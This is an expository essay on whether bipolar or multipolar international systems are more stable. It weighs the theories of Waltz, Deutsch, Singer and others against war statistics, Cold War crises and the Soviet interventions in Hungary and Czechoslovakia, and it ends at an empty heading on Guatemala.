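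Clearer examples of three-power systems are mostly ancient. For most of the third century BC, three kingdoms from Alexander the Great's former empire dominated the eastern Mediterranean. When Egypt, the strongest, weakened around 202 BC, the other two moved to take its possessions. This fits Schweller's fear of two powers combining against one, although it also shows the danger of a declining power, which exists in any system.

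If Schweller is right, stability does not rise steadily with each added power, and a two-power world that gains a third great power may become more dangerous before it becomes safer. The long-run process that Deutsch and Singer describe adds to this problem, because a system that is losing members has to pass through three powers before it reaches two.

### A mixed system

Rosecrance (1966), in *Bipolarity, multipolarity, and the future*, took neither side. He agreed with Deutsch and Singer that states in a world with many powers would be less obsessed with any one rival and have fewer arms races. But he expected more conflicts overall, because more states would have clashing interests, and thought the outcomes of those conflicts would be harder to predict. In a two-power world, he expected both leading powers to be so eager to expand, and so willing to take risks to do so, that tensions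 could hardly ease.

He therefore proposed a combination he called "bi-multipolar", in which two leading powers would limit conflicts among the other states, and those states would act as mediators and buffers between the two leaders. The combination was meant to keep both the restraint that Waltz saw at Suez and the cross-cutting ties that Deutsch and Singer wanted.

The two halves of Rosecrance's system require different relations between the leading powers. To limit other states' conflicts, the leading powers have to cooperate, or at least not back opposite sides, which they are unlikely to do while they see each other's gains as losses. If they do cooperate closely, the other states have less to mediate and less room to refuse them, and the arrangement starts to look like joint rule by the two powers. The system works best when the leaders are hostile enough to need buffers but friendly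 enough to stop other states' wars, and it is not clear what would keep their relations that way.

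## What does the statistical record of war show?

Waltz, Deutsch and Singer relied mostly on logic and a few well-known cases. From the late 1960s, other political scientists tried to settle the dispute by counting wars. Many used data from the Correlates of War, a research project founded by Singer that lists wars, alliances and national capabilities since 1816. These studies define stability as the absence of war, but how often wars begin and how large they become are separate questions. Rosecrance, for example, expected more conflicts among many powers but thought that each might matter less.

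### How often wars begin and how large they become

Wayman tested both questions on the major powers from 1815 to 1965. He called the system power bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of all major-power capabilities, and power multipolar when they held less. The multipolar years made up 34 percent of the period and had 27 percent of the wars. Wars were slightly less frequent when power was spread out, but the difference was not statistically significant.

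The difference in size was much bigger. Wayman measured size in nation-months, so a year of war between two states counts as 24. Three-quarters of the wars that began in multipolar years were large, including both world wars, compared with a quarter of those that began in bipolar years. Large wars that began in multipolar years made up about 20 percent of all the wars, and large wars that began in bipolar years made up about 18 percent. But there were almost twice as many bipolar years, so large wars began about twice as often per year under multipolarity.

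This supports Waltz, but he would have called the world multipolar in about four-fifths of the years that Wayman counts as bipolar. The cut-off of one half makes about 99 of the 150 years bipolar, and at most 20 of those came after 1945. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman (1988), in *Empirical Support for Systemic and Dyadic Explanations of International Conflict*, point out that only the world after 1945 meets Waltz's definition of bipolarity, at least since the Napoleonic Wars.

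The number of wars is also small. The list that Wayman drew on has thirty major-power wars, according to the political scientist Edward Mansfield's *The Distribution of Wars over Time* (1988). If Wayman's total was similar, the multipolar years had about eight wars, six of them large. Wayman reports that other cut-offs for polarity and size weaken the correlation but don't reverse it.

An earlier study, Michael Haas's *International Subsystems* (1970), had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Haas compared historical systems of states in Europe, Asia and Hawaii, which gave him more cases than the modern system alone would have, and concluded that two-power systems have "fewer but longer wars". But in his data, systems with more poles also tended to have more members, so their extra wars may have come from having more states rather than more great powers. Wayman objects that Haas seems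 to have classified whole eras as "bipolar" or "multipolar" by impression, without saying whether he was judging power or alliances.

Newer evidence also contradicts Haas on how long wars last. Nilsson (2021), in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, used a hazards model, which estimates how likely a war is to end at each point, given that it has lasted that long. He tested five measures of polarity on wars from 1816 to 1992 and found initial support for the idea that wars last longer on average when there are more poles. This fits Wayman's result, because longer wars have more nation-months.

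### Measuring the concentration of power

Other researchers have measured how concentrated power is instead of counting poles. Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced the best-known index, CON, in 1972. If there are *N* major powers and *s* is each one's share of their combined capabilities, then

CON = √[(Σ*s*² − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)]

Squaring the shares gives large states extra weight. The rest of the formula adjusts the scale so that CON is 0 when all the powers are equal and 1 when one of them has everything.

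Singer, Bremer and Stuckey compared CON, an index of how concentrated capabilities were among the major powers, with the amount of major-power war from 1820 to 1965. Greater concentration was associated with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth.

These results are hard to apply to the debate about two powers and many, because very different worlds can have the same CON.

| Major powers | Shares of capabilities (%) | CON |
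|---|---|---|
| Two giants and three small powers | 40, 40, 6.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 0.41 |
| One giant and four small powers | 50, 12.5, 12.5, 12.5, 12.5 | 0.38 |
| One slightly larger giant and four small powers | 52.7, 11.8, 11.8, 11.8, 11.8 | 0.41 |
| Five equal powers | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 |
| Two equal powers and no others | 50, 50 | 0 |

The CON index gives nearly the same score to a system with two dominant powers as to a system with one, and a small increase in the single dominant power's share makes the scores equal. Two equal superpowers with no other major powers get the same score as five equal powers. A system's CON score therefore doesn't show whether it is bipolar or multipolar.

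*Concentration, Polarity, and the Distribution of Power* (Mansfield 1993) treats concentration and polarity as separate features of the international system. An earlier article, *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (Mansfield 1992), splits concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality among them. The effect of each on the onset of war depended on the other, so adding a third power to two equal ones could have a different effect from adding a sixth to five unequal ones.

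Mansfield also found that wars were most frequent at middling levels of concentration and rarer at both extremes. A straight line fitted to such data slopes up or down depending on which part of the curve the data cover, so two periods can give opposite results even if the underlying pattern is the same. This might explain the contrast between the centuries, but the fit is imperfect because the twentieth century includes both ends of the curve. By Wayman's figures, power was least concentrated around 1900 and just before the Second World War. The outbreak of the Second World War near the low end does not contradict Mansfield, because he studied how often wars occurred, regardless of their size.

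In *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, Ray and Bentley (2010) note that one book called CON, the index of power concentration, the single most potent predictor of conflict between states, but they found that nearly four decades of research on it had produced inconsistent results. They blame weak theories about why concentration should matter, not flaws in the index. That may be right for conflict in general, but even a perfect theory of concentration would not show whether two dominant powers are safer than one. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that there is also no consensus on whether pairs of states with equal or unequal power are more likely to get into military disputes.

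### Do tight blocs lead to war?

The statistics on bloc polarity give some support to Deutsch and Singer, at least for the twentieth century. When the major powers' alliances became looser over five years, less war tended to follow in the next five (a correlation of −0.48). Wayman also compared changes in alliances with later changes in the amount of war and found a correlation of −0.56. This accounts for about 31 percent of the variation, but it is based on only about a dozen observations.

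In the nineteenth century the relationship was reversed, and looser alliances tended to come before more war. Wayman suggests that governments that feared war may have left their blocs to keep their options open. If so, the same fear caused both the loosening and the war. Similarly, governments that expect a war look for allies, so the tight blocs of the twentieth century may have been an early sign of war rather than a cause of it.

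Bueno de Mesquita's findings for the twentieth century partly match Wayman's. He found that wars were closely linked to blocs becoming tighter. But he also found more war when there were more blocs, which seems to contradict Wayman. Much of the difference arises because Wayman counted only major powers, while Bueno de Mesquita included every state and gave each bloc equal weight. In his data for 1960, for example, Finland and Mongolia formed a bloc, which raised the number of possible pairs of blocs from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have.

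Bueno de Mesquita's measure ranks the 1950s among the four decades with the most scattered alliances, while Wayman's ranks them as the most bipolar decade since the Napoleonic Wars. Wayman's measure is better for studying war among great powers. But he compared it with eight earlier ones and found that some had little or no relation to each other, so a study's conclusion about blocs can depend heavily on the measure it uses.

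### Does uncertainty make leaders cautious?

Bueno de Mesquita also argued that leaders' reactions to uncertainty depend on their attitudes to risk. Much of the debate rests instead on the assumption that most leaders react in the same way, whether by miscalculating, as Waltz expected, or by becoming careful, as others expected.

Suppose a government has territory worth 50 units and could start a war that is equally likely to leave it with 100 or with nothing. On average it would end up with 50 either way. A leader who dislikes risk will stay at peace, and one who likes risk will fight. If having more powers makes a war's outcome less certain, it will restrain the first leader and encourage the second. When the two types are equally common, these effects cancel out, so the number of powers makes no difference on average.

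Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman tested whether the structure of the international system affected the risk of war in European crises from 1816 to 1965. The distribution of power, the number of poles and the tightness of blocs did not seem to affect it. Their estimates of what individual leaders stood to gain or lose predicted war better. These results count against both sides of the polarity debate, but they are not strong evidence that polarity has no effect. Major-power wars began in only 6 of the 140 years with complete data, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

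### Older wars and three-power systems

In 1991, Ted Hopf looked for more cases further back, in Europe between 1495 and 1559, when he thought a multipolar system became bipolar. He found little difference in the amount of war and argued that the balance between attack and defence mattered more. That explanation has problems too, because *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) found that wars were less frequent when attack had the advantage, while the usual theory predicts more.

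William Thompson's 1986 study used naval strength to measure polarity from 1494 to 1983. He found that periods with one dominant or nearly dominant power were less warlike than those with two or more. This finding supports neither side of the 1964 dispute, and it depends on who counts as dominant. Jack Levy, in a 1985 study of polarity, dated hegemony to 1556–1588, 1659–1713 and 1797–1815, while Robert Gilpin dated British hegemony to 1815–1914. Levy's dates include most of the Napoleonic Wars and Gilpin's include a fairly peaceful century, and that difference alone can easily change how warlike hegemony appears.

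Mansfield applied several of these datings to the same wars and got very different results. The lists of wars are not much more reliable than the dates, because scholars disagree about which conflicts to include and when they began. Mansfield found that the main lists were only weakly correlated with one another.

The evidence on three-power systems comes from even earlier periods. In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, Motin (2024) argues that systems with three great powers are more warlike than those with two or many. He counts central wars, which he defines as intense wars that involve most of the great powers and could threaten the survival of at least one. His cases are the Hellenistic kingdoms after Alexander, with four central wars between 281 and 202 BC, and two periods when three states divided China, with three central wars from AD 214 to 264 and two from 535 to 577.

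That is nine central wars in 171 years, or about one every 19 years. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, writes that wars for general dominance have occurred at least once or twice a century since 1500. The two definitions differ, and under Motin's a war more easily counts as central when there are only three powers, because it needs to involve only two of them to include a majority, compared with four in a system of six.

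Motin chose cases that differed in culture, geography and technology, so that the number of powers would be the main thing they had in common. But in all three, the rivals were also fighting over the remains of a larger empire that they wanted to reunite, which is another likely cause of war. Three powers without that ambition might fight less often. The cases fit Schweller's fear that three-power systems are unstable, but they can't show how much of the fighting happened because there were three powers.

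### One modern case and a long peace

The modern evidence for Waltz's theory comes largely from one case, the Cold War. Levy reports that great-power wars have become rarer but more severe over the past five centuries, and that the period since 1945 is the longest peace among great powers in that time. Comparing the Cold War with earlier centuries therefore can't separate the effect of having two great powers from the effects of nuclear weapons and whatever was already making great-power wars rarer.

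Long peaces have also happened with several great powers. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, which concerns whether war has declined, cites Azar Gat's observation that the nineteenth century had two. Europe's great powers did not fight each other from 1815 to 1854 or from 1871 to 1914, about 40 years each time. Both peaces were shorter than the one since 1945, but the Cold War's two-power system lasted only slightly longer than they did.

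Luck could explain the absence of major-power war during the Cold War. In Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's data, such a war began in about 4.3 percent of years. If every year had this chance, independently of the others, the probability of going 45 years without one would be 14 percent, which is too high to rule out luck. For the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, the probability is only about 3 percent, which suggests that something may have changed. But the rate comes from only six years with wars, and if the true rate were half as high, the probability of going 81 years without one would be about 17 percent. The calculation also leaves out the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other and which some scholars would count as a war between great powers.

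Aaron Clauset studied the peace since 1945 more formally in 2018, using 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. The sizes of wars have a fat tail, meaning that enormous wars are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Long quiet periods and sudden catastrophes can therefore occur without any change in the underlying risk. Clauset concluded that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically significant evidence of a lasting change. The record is still too short to tell whether the risk of war has changed. If the risk did fall after 1945, having two great powers can't be the whole reason, because the peace has continued for more than thirty years since the Soviet Union dissolved.

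The statistics therefore give no good reason to think that wars begin more or less often with two powers than with many. They moderately favour Waltz on the size of wars, because Wayman's and Nilsson's results both suggest that wars tend to be larger or longer when there are more strong powers. But Wayman measures size in nation-months, which depend on how many states fight and for how long, not on how many people die. A nuclear war that destroyed two countries in a week would add about half a nation-month, and he would have classed it as small.

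## Did the Cold War rivalry keep the peace and check each superpower?

War statistics can't show why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a major war with each other. The Cold War's crises are more useful, because the main explanations imply different things about when and why the two sides would be careful. Whether the rivalry also kept either country from dominating the world is a question about a different kind of stability.

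### Two poles, nuclear weapons or the memory of war

Mearsheimer credits the historian John Lewis Gaddis with coining the phrase "long peace" for the years after 1945. In his 1986 article of that name, Gaddis argued that a two-power system was simple enough to work without especially skilled leaders. He also attributed the peace to nuclear weapons, spy satellites, and unwritten rules, such as tolerating the other side's sphere of influence.

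Waltz at first attributed the peace mainly to the two-power structure. He thought nuclear weapons could not fully explain it because they had not created that structure. He argued in 1979 that even if nobody had ever split the atom, the United States and the Soviet Union would have been far stronger militarily than any other country, and each would still have been the other's greatest threat. They would therefore have had the same reasons to watch each other and respond early.

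Waltz later gave nuclear weapons much more credit for keeping the peace. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he called them "the second force working for peace", alongside bipolarity. He argued that coming close to victory is dangerous for an attacker because it invites nuclear retaliation, and that a state that can retaliate has less need to conquer territory for its own protection. He also thought nuclear weapons make relative strength easier to judge. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, but one side's better missiles do not stop the other side's missiles from working.

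This change weakened Waltz's case for two poles, as an essay from E-International Relations argues. If nuclear weapons prevent the miscalculations he feared among many powers, five nuclear powers might be as careful as two. Waltz explained why the spread of nuclear weapons would not create new poles. Middle-sized states cannot form one by pooling their arsenals, because using the weapons could be suicidal for all of them, and no government will leave that decision to another. This explains why a two-power system might last, but it doesn't show that peace depends on having one.

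The political scientist John Mueller doubted that the weapons were necessary at all. Mueller (1988), in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, gives four other reasons for the peace:

- The Second World War had killed about 50 million people, and few who had lived through it wanted another.
- The only two states able to start a new world war were victors who were fairly satisfied with what they had.
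- Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over major war.
- Both sides believed that a small fight could easily grow into a huge one.

He argues that even without nuclear weapons, a Soviet army that conquered Western Europe could not have stopped American factories from supplying a long war to retake it. Soviet leaders knew what those factories could do, since the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks during the Second World War.

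But Mueller also says that the governments that started the two world wars expected to avoid long wars of attrition, and fear of a long war does not deter a leader who expects a short one. Robert Jervis, who replied to Mueller in 1988, stressed that a nuclear war could very quickly devastate the winner as well as the loser. Hitler could hope that his tanks would defeat France in weeks, but it is much harder to hope for an easy victory over an enemy that can still destroy your cities after its army has lost. Mueller accepts that nuclear weapons might help in extreme cases, such as a reckless leader or a huge crisis in Central Europe, but he regards them as extra protection against a war that is already very unlikely.

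### What the crises show

All three explanations predict caution, but they differ on when it should be strongest.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Awkward evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two poles | Frequent crises but steady caution for as long as there are two powers | The peace continued after 1991 |
| Nuclear weapons | More caution once both sides can retaliate after an attack | Both sides were already careful in 1948, when only one had the bomb |
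| Memory and contentment | Most caution soon after 1945, then less as memories fade | Many of the worst crises came early |

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin. Only the United States had nuclear weapons at the time, and Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980), in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, ask why Stalin took such a chance. The American monopoly evidently did not deter the blockade. The United States then flew supplies over the blockade instead of fighting its way through, and the Soviets did not shoot down the planes. Fear of another world war explains this restraint better than mutual nuclear deterrence, which did not yet exist.

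By the next major Berlin crisis, both sides had large nuclear arsenals. American and Soviet tanks faced each other for about 16 hours at Checkpoint Charlie in October 1961, then backed away in stages. Any of the three explanations could account for this.

The Cuban missile crisis a year later is the usual example of nuclear caution. Nikita Khrushchev secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and Khrushchev agreed to remove them. Waltz asks why either man would have fought when he couldn't win much and might lose everything. But Kugler and colleagues point out that both sides faced nuclear war and only one backed down, so fear of retaliation cannot fully explain the outcome. The United States also had more nuclear weapons and much stronger conventional forces around Cuba. Mueller adds that memories of both world wars seem to have affected Khrushchev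 as much as the prospect of nuclear war did. A very cautious leader would probably not have sent the missiles.

The trend over the following decades gives more support to the view that nuclear weapons kept the peace. Mearsheimer counts no East-West crisis in Europe after 1963. He notes that the Cold War order became steadier with time, whereas relations among the great powers worsened towards the end of both long peaces of the nineteenth century. If memory of war had been the main cause of peace, relations would more likely have worsened as that memory faded. The number of poles cannot explain the improvement either, because it stayed constant, as Copeland's objection to Waltz implies. During the 1960s, however, both sides built nuclear forces that were much more likely to survive a first strike. They also came to accept the division of Germany, which had been their most dangerous dispute,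 so the weapons may not account for all of the improvement.

In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other on their border, but the two nuclear powers also stopped short of a major war, even though China was not one of the two poles. This doesn't prove that nuclear weapons prevented a larger war, but it shows that restraint does not require both sides to be superpowers.

In *The Long Peace, the End of the Cold War, and the Failure of Realism*, Richard Ned Lebow (1994) argues against realists that the structure of the international system does not determine what states do. Realists explained the Soviet Union's retreat from its empire only after it had happened. Meanwhile, the democratic industrial countries had built a community whose members no longer treated each other as military threats, partly because they feared the consequences of unrestrained rivalry. He thinks governments can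 recognise the dangers of anarchy and deliberately change how they deal with one another.

A realist could answer that these countries became friends under American protection while facing a common enemy, so their friendship was partly a product of the two-power system. That is plausible for the 1950s but less convincing for the years after the Soviet collapse, when the enemy was gone and they still did not prepare to fight each other. Lebow's criticism is strongest against the claim that structure alone kept the peace, and much weaker against the more modest claim that having only one serious rival made some mistakes less likely.

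### False alarms and luck

Deterrence works by making a deliberate attack look foolish, which doesn't help much if one side wrongly thinks the other has already attacked. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine near Cuba to the surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for use, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it.

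In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Six weeks later, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Some historians doubt that Soviet leaders expected an attack.

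None of the three explanations is very reassuring about 1983. The Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War very well, including Germany's surprise attack in 1941. Such a memory can make a government both hate war and believe more readily that one is about to start. Nuclear weapons gave both sides a reason not to attack but left very little time to check a warning. And if two dominant powers are bound to focus their fears on each other, as Waltz thought, each is more likely to believe a false alarm.

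Mueller distinguishes crisis stability from general stability. Two countries have crisis stability if each is confident that it could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate. They have general stability if both greatly prefer peace to war, whatever the military balance. For example, the United States could attack Canada with little fear of retaliation, but nobody expects it to. Mueller thinks the superpowers had a great deal of general stability, which would have made their leaders reluctant to believe a warning of attack. Petrov's decision fits this to some extent, but it was one officer's judgment.

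The absence of nuclear war is little guide to how lucky the world was. Suppose there were ten incidents as serious as these. If each had a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the probability of surviving all ten was about 90 percent. If each had a 5 percent chance, it was about 60 percent. Survival was only about one and a half times as likely at the lower risk, so it is weak evidence that the risk was low.

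### How each superpower limited the other

The rivalry's effect on hegemony is easier to see than its effect on peace. Each superpower could make the other's plans harder to carry out, and often kept the other from getting everything it wanted.

In Korea, each camp stopped the other from taking the whole country. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 with Stalin's approval, and an American-led force drove the invaders back. The Americans then entered the North and tried to unify the country on their own terms. China sent a huge army, Soviet pilots secretly joined the air war, and the front settled near the original border. Mueller notes that the Americans justified their restraint by the danger of a wider war with the Soviet Union. He also thinks the war made the Americans less eager to overthrow communist governments, and that Moscow learned not to support another open invasion of that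 kind.

Korea doesn't fit neatly into a theory about two powers, though. Chinese soldiers were the main force that stopped the American advance, and China then had no nuclear weapons and was not a superpower. Its alliance with the Soviet Union made it riskier for the United States to attack China itself, but the check came from a third state backed by a superpower.

Cuba is a clearer case of superpower protection. In April 1961 the United States backed an invasion by about 1,400 Cuban exiles, which failed at the Bay of Pigs. During the missile crisis, American leaders considered a full invasion, but the settlement included a conditional American promise not to invade and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Fidel Castro's government therefore survived about 90 miles from Florida. But Castro stayed in power until 2008, long after the Soviet Union collapsed, so Soviet protection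 was not the only thing keeping him there.

Each superpower checked the other during the Middle East war of October 1973. Israel had surrounded Egypt's Third Army, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might send troops on his own if the United States would not act jointly with him. The United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, and no Soviet troops arrived. It also pressed Israel to stop and let supplies through, so the Third Army survived and Israel's victory was less complete than it might have been. It is uncertain how much the alert contributed. Mueller cites Richard Betts's view that its influence on the Soviets is doubtful, and that its conventional part would have been enough anyway.

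These examples don't show that a rival prevents a superpower from using force. The United States sent more than half a million troops to Vietnam even though the Soviet Union and China were arming the other side. Fear of Chinese intervention helped keep American ground forces out of North Vietnam, and Soviet weapons increased American losses, but neither prevented the war. The rivalry restrained each superpower even less within its own sphere. The United States had talked of liberating Eastern Europe, but it did not fight for Hungary in 1956. Having two superpowers made it harder for either to dominate the world, but one or the other still dominated many countries.

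### Did the United States use force more freely after 1991?

After the Soviet Union dissolved, the United States had no equal rival to check it. It bombed Serbia in 1999 over Russian objections, invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, and joined the air campaign against the Libyan government in 2011. In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro counted 13 years of American war in the first 22 years after the Cold War, or about 59 percent. The main American fighting in Korea and Vietnam took up about 11 of the Cold War's roughly 45 years, or 24 percent.

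Monteiro argued that a small state that quarrels with the only great power has no other great power to protect it. It can give in or try to make itself harder to attack, for example by seeking nuclear weapons, but trying to do so may provoke an attack. If the great power withdraws, it no longer restrains smaller states, and they may fight each other. He therefore expected wars to continue whichever strategy the United States chose.

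A great power can also become less predictable when it has no rival. Waltz's example is Bosnia, where the United States failed to respond to a genocidal war until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election. Waltz argues that the United States then acted to keep its leading position in Europe, not for its own security. With no serious threat to focus on, its foreign policy could follow domestic politics much more closely. Lind, in *The Multipolar Mirage*, treats intervention in other countries' politics, sometimes by violence, as normal behaviour for great powers in general.

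The figures do not prove that unipolarity caused the extra years of war after 1991. The September 11 attacks led directly to the war in Afghanistan, which accounts for many of those years, and the United States might have attacked the Taliban even if a strong Soviet Union had still bordered Afghanistan. The later wars were also smaller for Americans, with about 7,000 service members killed in Afghanistan and Iraq, compared with more than 90,000 in Korea and Vietnam. Local people suffered far more than Americans did, and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently after 2003.

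Wohlforth addressed a different danger in 1999, that other states would challenge the United States. He argued that an obvious American lead would discourage them. He thought geography helped too, because the next strongest states were close together in Europe and Asia, while the United States was an ocean away. If one of them tried to catch up, its neighbours would probably worry about it before worrying about America. He therefore expected peace among the great powers and a long period of American dominance.

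Waltz replied that unipolarity is the least durable arrangement. He argued that a dominant state takes on too many tasks and exhausts itself, and that other states fear how it will behave even when its intentions are good. But he could not say when a new balance would form, so a few decades of American dominance do not refute him.

The years after 1991 fit both Wohlforth's account and Monteiro's, since the United States often fought weaker states but no other great power. Someone who mainly wants to avoid nuclear war between great powers has reason to prefer a world with one superpower to the Cold War. But a government in a dispute with the only superpower has reason to want a second one, provided the second is willing to protect it and doesn't ask for too much in return.

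### What the rivalry cost

The Cold War was peaceful for most Europeans. Mearsheimer estimates that the two armed conflicts in Europe between 1945 and 1990, in Hungary and Cyprus, killed no more than about 15,000 people. Wars elsewhere were far deadlier. Common estimates are two to three million deaths in Korea, one to more than three million in Vietnam, and half a million to two million in Afghanistan during the Soviet war, for a total of roughly three and a half to eight million.

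The superpowers did not cause all of these deaths. Koreans, Vietnamese and Afghans had their own reasons to fight, and some wars would have happened anyway. But outside money, weapons and troops let them fight on a much larger scale, and each superpower had a reason to keep its partner from losing. These were among the limited wars that Waltz accepted, along with unnecessary arms, as consequences of overreaction, though Korea lost around a tenth of its population.

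The superpowers also built an extraordinary number of unnecessary weapons. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, almost all of them American or Soviet. This is hard to justify even on Waltz's later view, because he thought a fairly small force was enough to deter an attack as long as some of it would survive. Rivalry may not fully explain the excess. Kugler and colleagues describe a competing explanation in which military organisations start from last year's budget and push for a little more, whatever the enemy does. If that explanation is largely right, a less hostile relationship would have reduced the arsenals less than one might expect.

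The superpowers eventually agreed on some limits, usually after a scare. Miller, Legvold and Freedman, in *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, trace later efforts to establish nuclear order to the crises and near misses of the early Cold War. The two governments set up a direct communications link in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, less than a year after the Cuban crisis. Khrushchev's government now lectured the Chinese communists that "the atomic bomb does not respect the class principle", according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Arms Control*. Earlier agreements, such as the 1959 treaty that kept military bases out of Antarctica, did not limit the main arsenals, and the first treaty that did came in 1972.

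Agreements did not end the danger. In June 1973, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to consult each other urgently if there was a risk of nuclear war. Four months later, during the Middle East war, the United States raised its nuclear alert without consulting Moscow first.

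## How did each superpower keep its bloc in line?

Each superpower intervened most freely in its own sphere of influence, where the other was least likely to resist. Nearly all the countries in which they intervened kept their formal independence, so the Cold War order looks stable if stability means the survival of its members. Hungary and Guatemala both survived as states, but a superpower decided who would govern each of them.

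### Why an ally's politics became a security matter

Each superpower feared losing any ally because it counted the other's gains as its own losses. Who governs a country largely determines which side it takes, so each superpower had reason to worry about its allies' elections, strikes and party quarrels long before anyone there proposed changing sides.

In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) explains why leaders sometimes try to replace a government instead of bargaining with it. Bargaining requires new threats or payments every time interests clash, whereas a government with the same aims should cooperate without being asked. She argues that leaders attempt regime change only if the conflict of interest looks permanent and a suitable replacement is available. The weaker government often can't give in, because meeting the stronger state's demands would alienate its supporters at home.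 For example, a president who abandons land reform to please a superpower may lose office anyway.

Leaders on both sides also worried that one successful defection would encourage others, even though Waltz was probably right that losing one small ally could not upset the balance between the superpowers.

### Hungary in 1956

On 22 October 1956, students in Budapest drew up demands that included free elections. Demonstrations the next day turned into fighting, and Ernő Gerő, the unpopular head of the Hungarian communist party, asked for Soviet troops. Békés finds in *Sixty Years On* that Soviet leaders hesitated because they were busy with a similar crisis in Poland. Anastas Mikoyan, who knew Hungary best, wanted to let the reform communist Imre Nagy try to restore order first, but his colleagues overruled him. The troops who entered Budapest on 24 October were too few to end the protests,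 and their arrival turned scattered fighting into a revolt against Soviet rule.

On 30 October the Presidium, the small committee that ran the Soviet party, agreed to withdraw the troops if Nagy, by now prime minister, asked. The next day it decided to crush the revolt. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* for 31 October, Nikita Khrushchev argues that leaving Hungary "will give a great boost to the Americans, English, and French", who would see it as weakness. Britain and France were then attacking Egypt, which may have made a retreat look worse. Békés thinks Soviet leaders would have acted much the same without the Suez crisis, because they acted similarly in Czechoslovakia twelve years later.

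Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders were briefly ready to let Hungary leave the bloc. Mark Kramer and Vladimir Zubok think another outcome was possible. Békés replies that the offer of 30 October depended on Hungary staying communist and in the bloc, which Nagy could no longer guarantee. Even Mikoyan, the most lenient of the Soviet leaders, said on 1 November that they could not let Hungary leave their camp. Békés's argument is more convincing, though both sides rely on one official's fragmentary notes.

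Hungary's declaration of neutrality did not cause the decision to invade, because Nagy announced it on 1 November, a day after the Presidium had decided. He announced Hungary's withdrawal from the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet-led military alliance) the same day. According to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive of a report by the Soviet ambassador, Yuri Andropov, Nagy protested that Soviet troops were still entering the country and said Hungary would leave the Pact and ask the United Nations to guarantee its neutrality. Granville describes a school of thought in which the Hungarians provoked Moscow by going too far, especially by taking these two steps and allowing several parties. The return of other parties is a more plausible cause, because Nagy had announced it on 30 October.

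Soviet forces attacked on 4 November and installed a government under János Kádár. That day Vyacheslav Molotov, a senior member of the Presidium, urged his colleagues to influence Kádár so that Hungary did not "go the route of Yugoslavia", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Yugoslavia was communist but outside Soviet control. About 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers died in the fighting, about 200,000 people fled, and Kádár's government hanged Nagy in 1958.

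American officials talked of liberation, but Békés finds that they had no plan for an uprising. They took the matter to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the Brezhnev doctrine

Alexander Dubček, who became head of the Czechoslovak communist party in January 1968, tried to avoid Nagy's fate by promising that his country would stay in the Warsaw Pact. At home, his government ended censorship and let people form independent political clubs. Soviet leaders feared that the party would lose control and that the reforms would spread to neighbouring countries.

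Soviet leaders spent about eight months trying to get Czechoslovak leaders to reverse course themselves. Békés calls this approach the Mikoyan doctrine, after the advice the Presidium had rejected in 1956: look for a political solution, let local forces restore order, and send Soviet troops only if both fail. When it failed in Czechoslovakia, Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded on the night of 20 August 1968. The Czechoslovak army did not fight, but the invasion killed more than a hundred civilians.

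The invaders had expected local communists to form a new government, but too few came forward. Soviet leaders instead took Dubček to Moscow and made him accept the presence of their troops. Gustáv Husák replaced him in April 1969, brought back censorship and expelled more than 300,000 people from the party.

In September 1968 the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* published a justification for the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and Leonid Brezhnev repeated the argument to the Polish party congress in November. He said that any attempt by hostile forces to turn a socialist country back towards capitalism was a problem for all socialist countries. Western commentators called this the Brezhnev doctrine. It made a country's sovereignty depend on its form of government, although the Warsaw Pact's members had promised in their treaty not to interfere in each other's internal affairs.

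Romania refused to join the invasion of Czechoslovakia and condemned it, but the Soviet Union did not invade Romania. Békés explains that Moscow tolerated some independence at home, as in Poland and Kádár's Hungary, or some independence abroad, as in Romania, but never both in one country. Dubček does not fit this rule well, because he was loyal abroad and reformed only at home. Soviet leaders seem to have cared most that the communist party kept its monopoly on power, and Romania's party never put that in doubt. Crump (2016) also sees similar dynamics in the Soviet reactions of 1956 and 1968.

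President Lyndon Johnson publicly condemned the invasion. Békés notes that within weeks Johnson was proposing a summit with Brezhnev on Vietnam, the Middle East and missile defence.

### Guatemala in 1954

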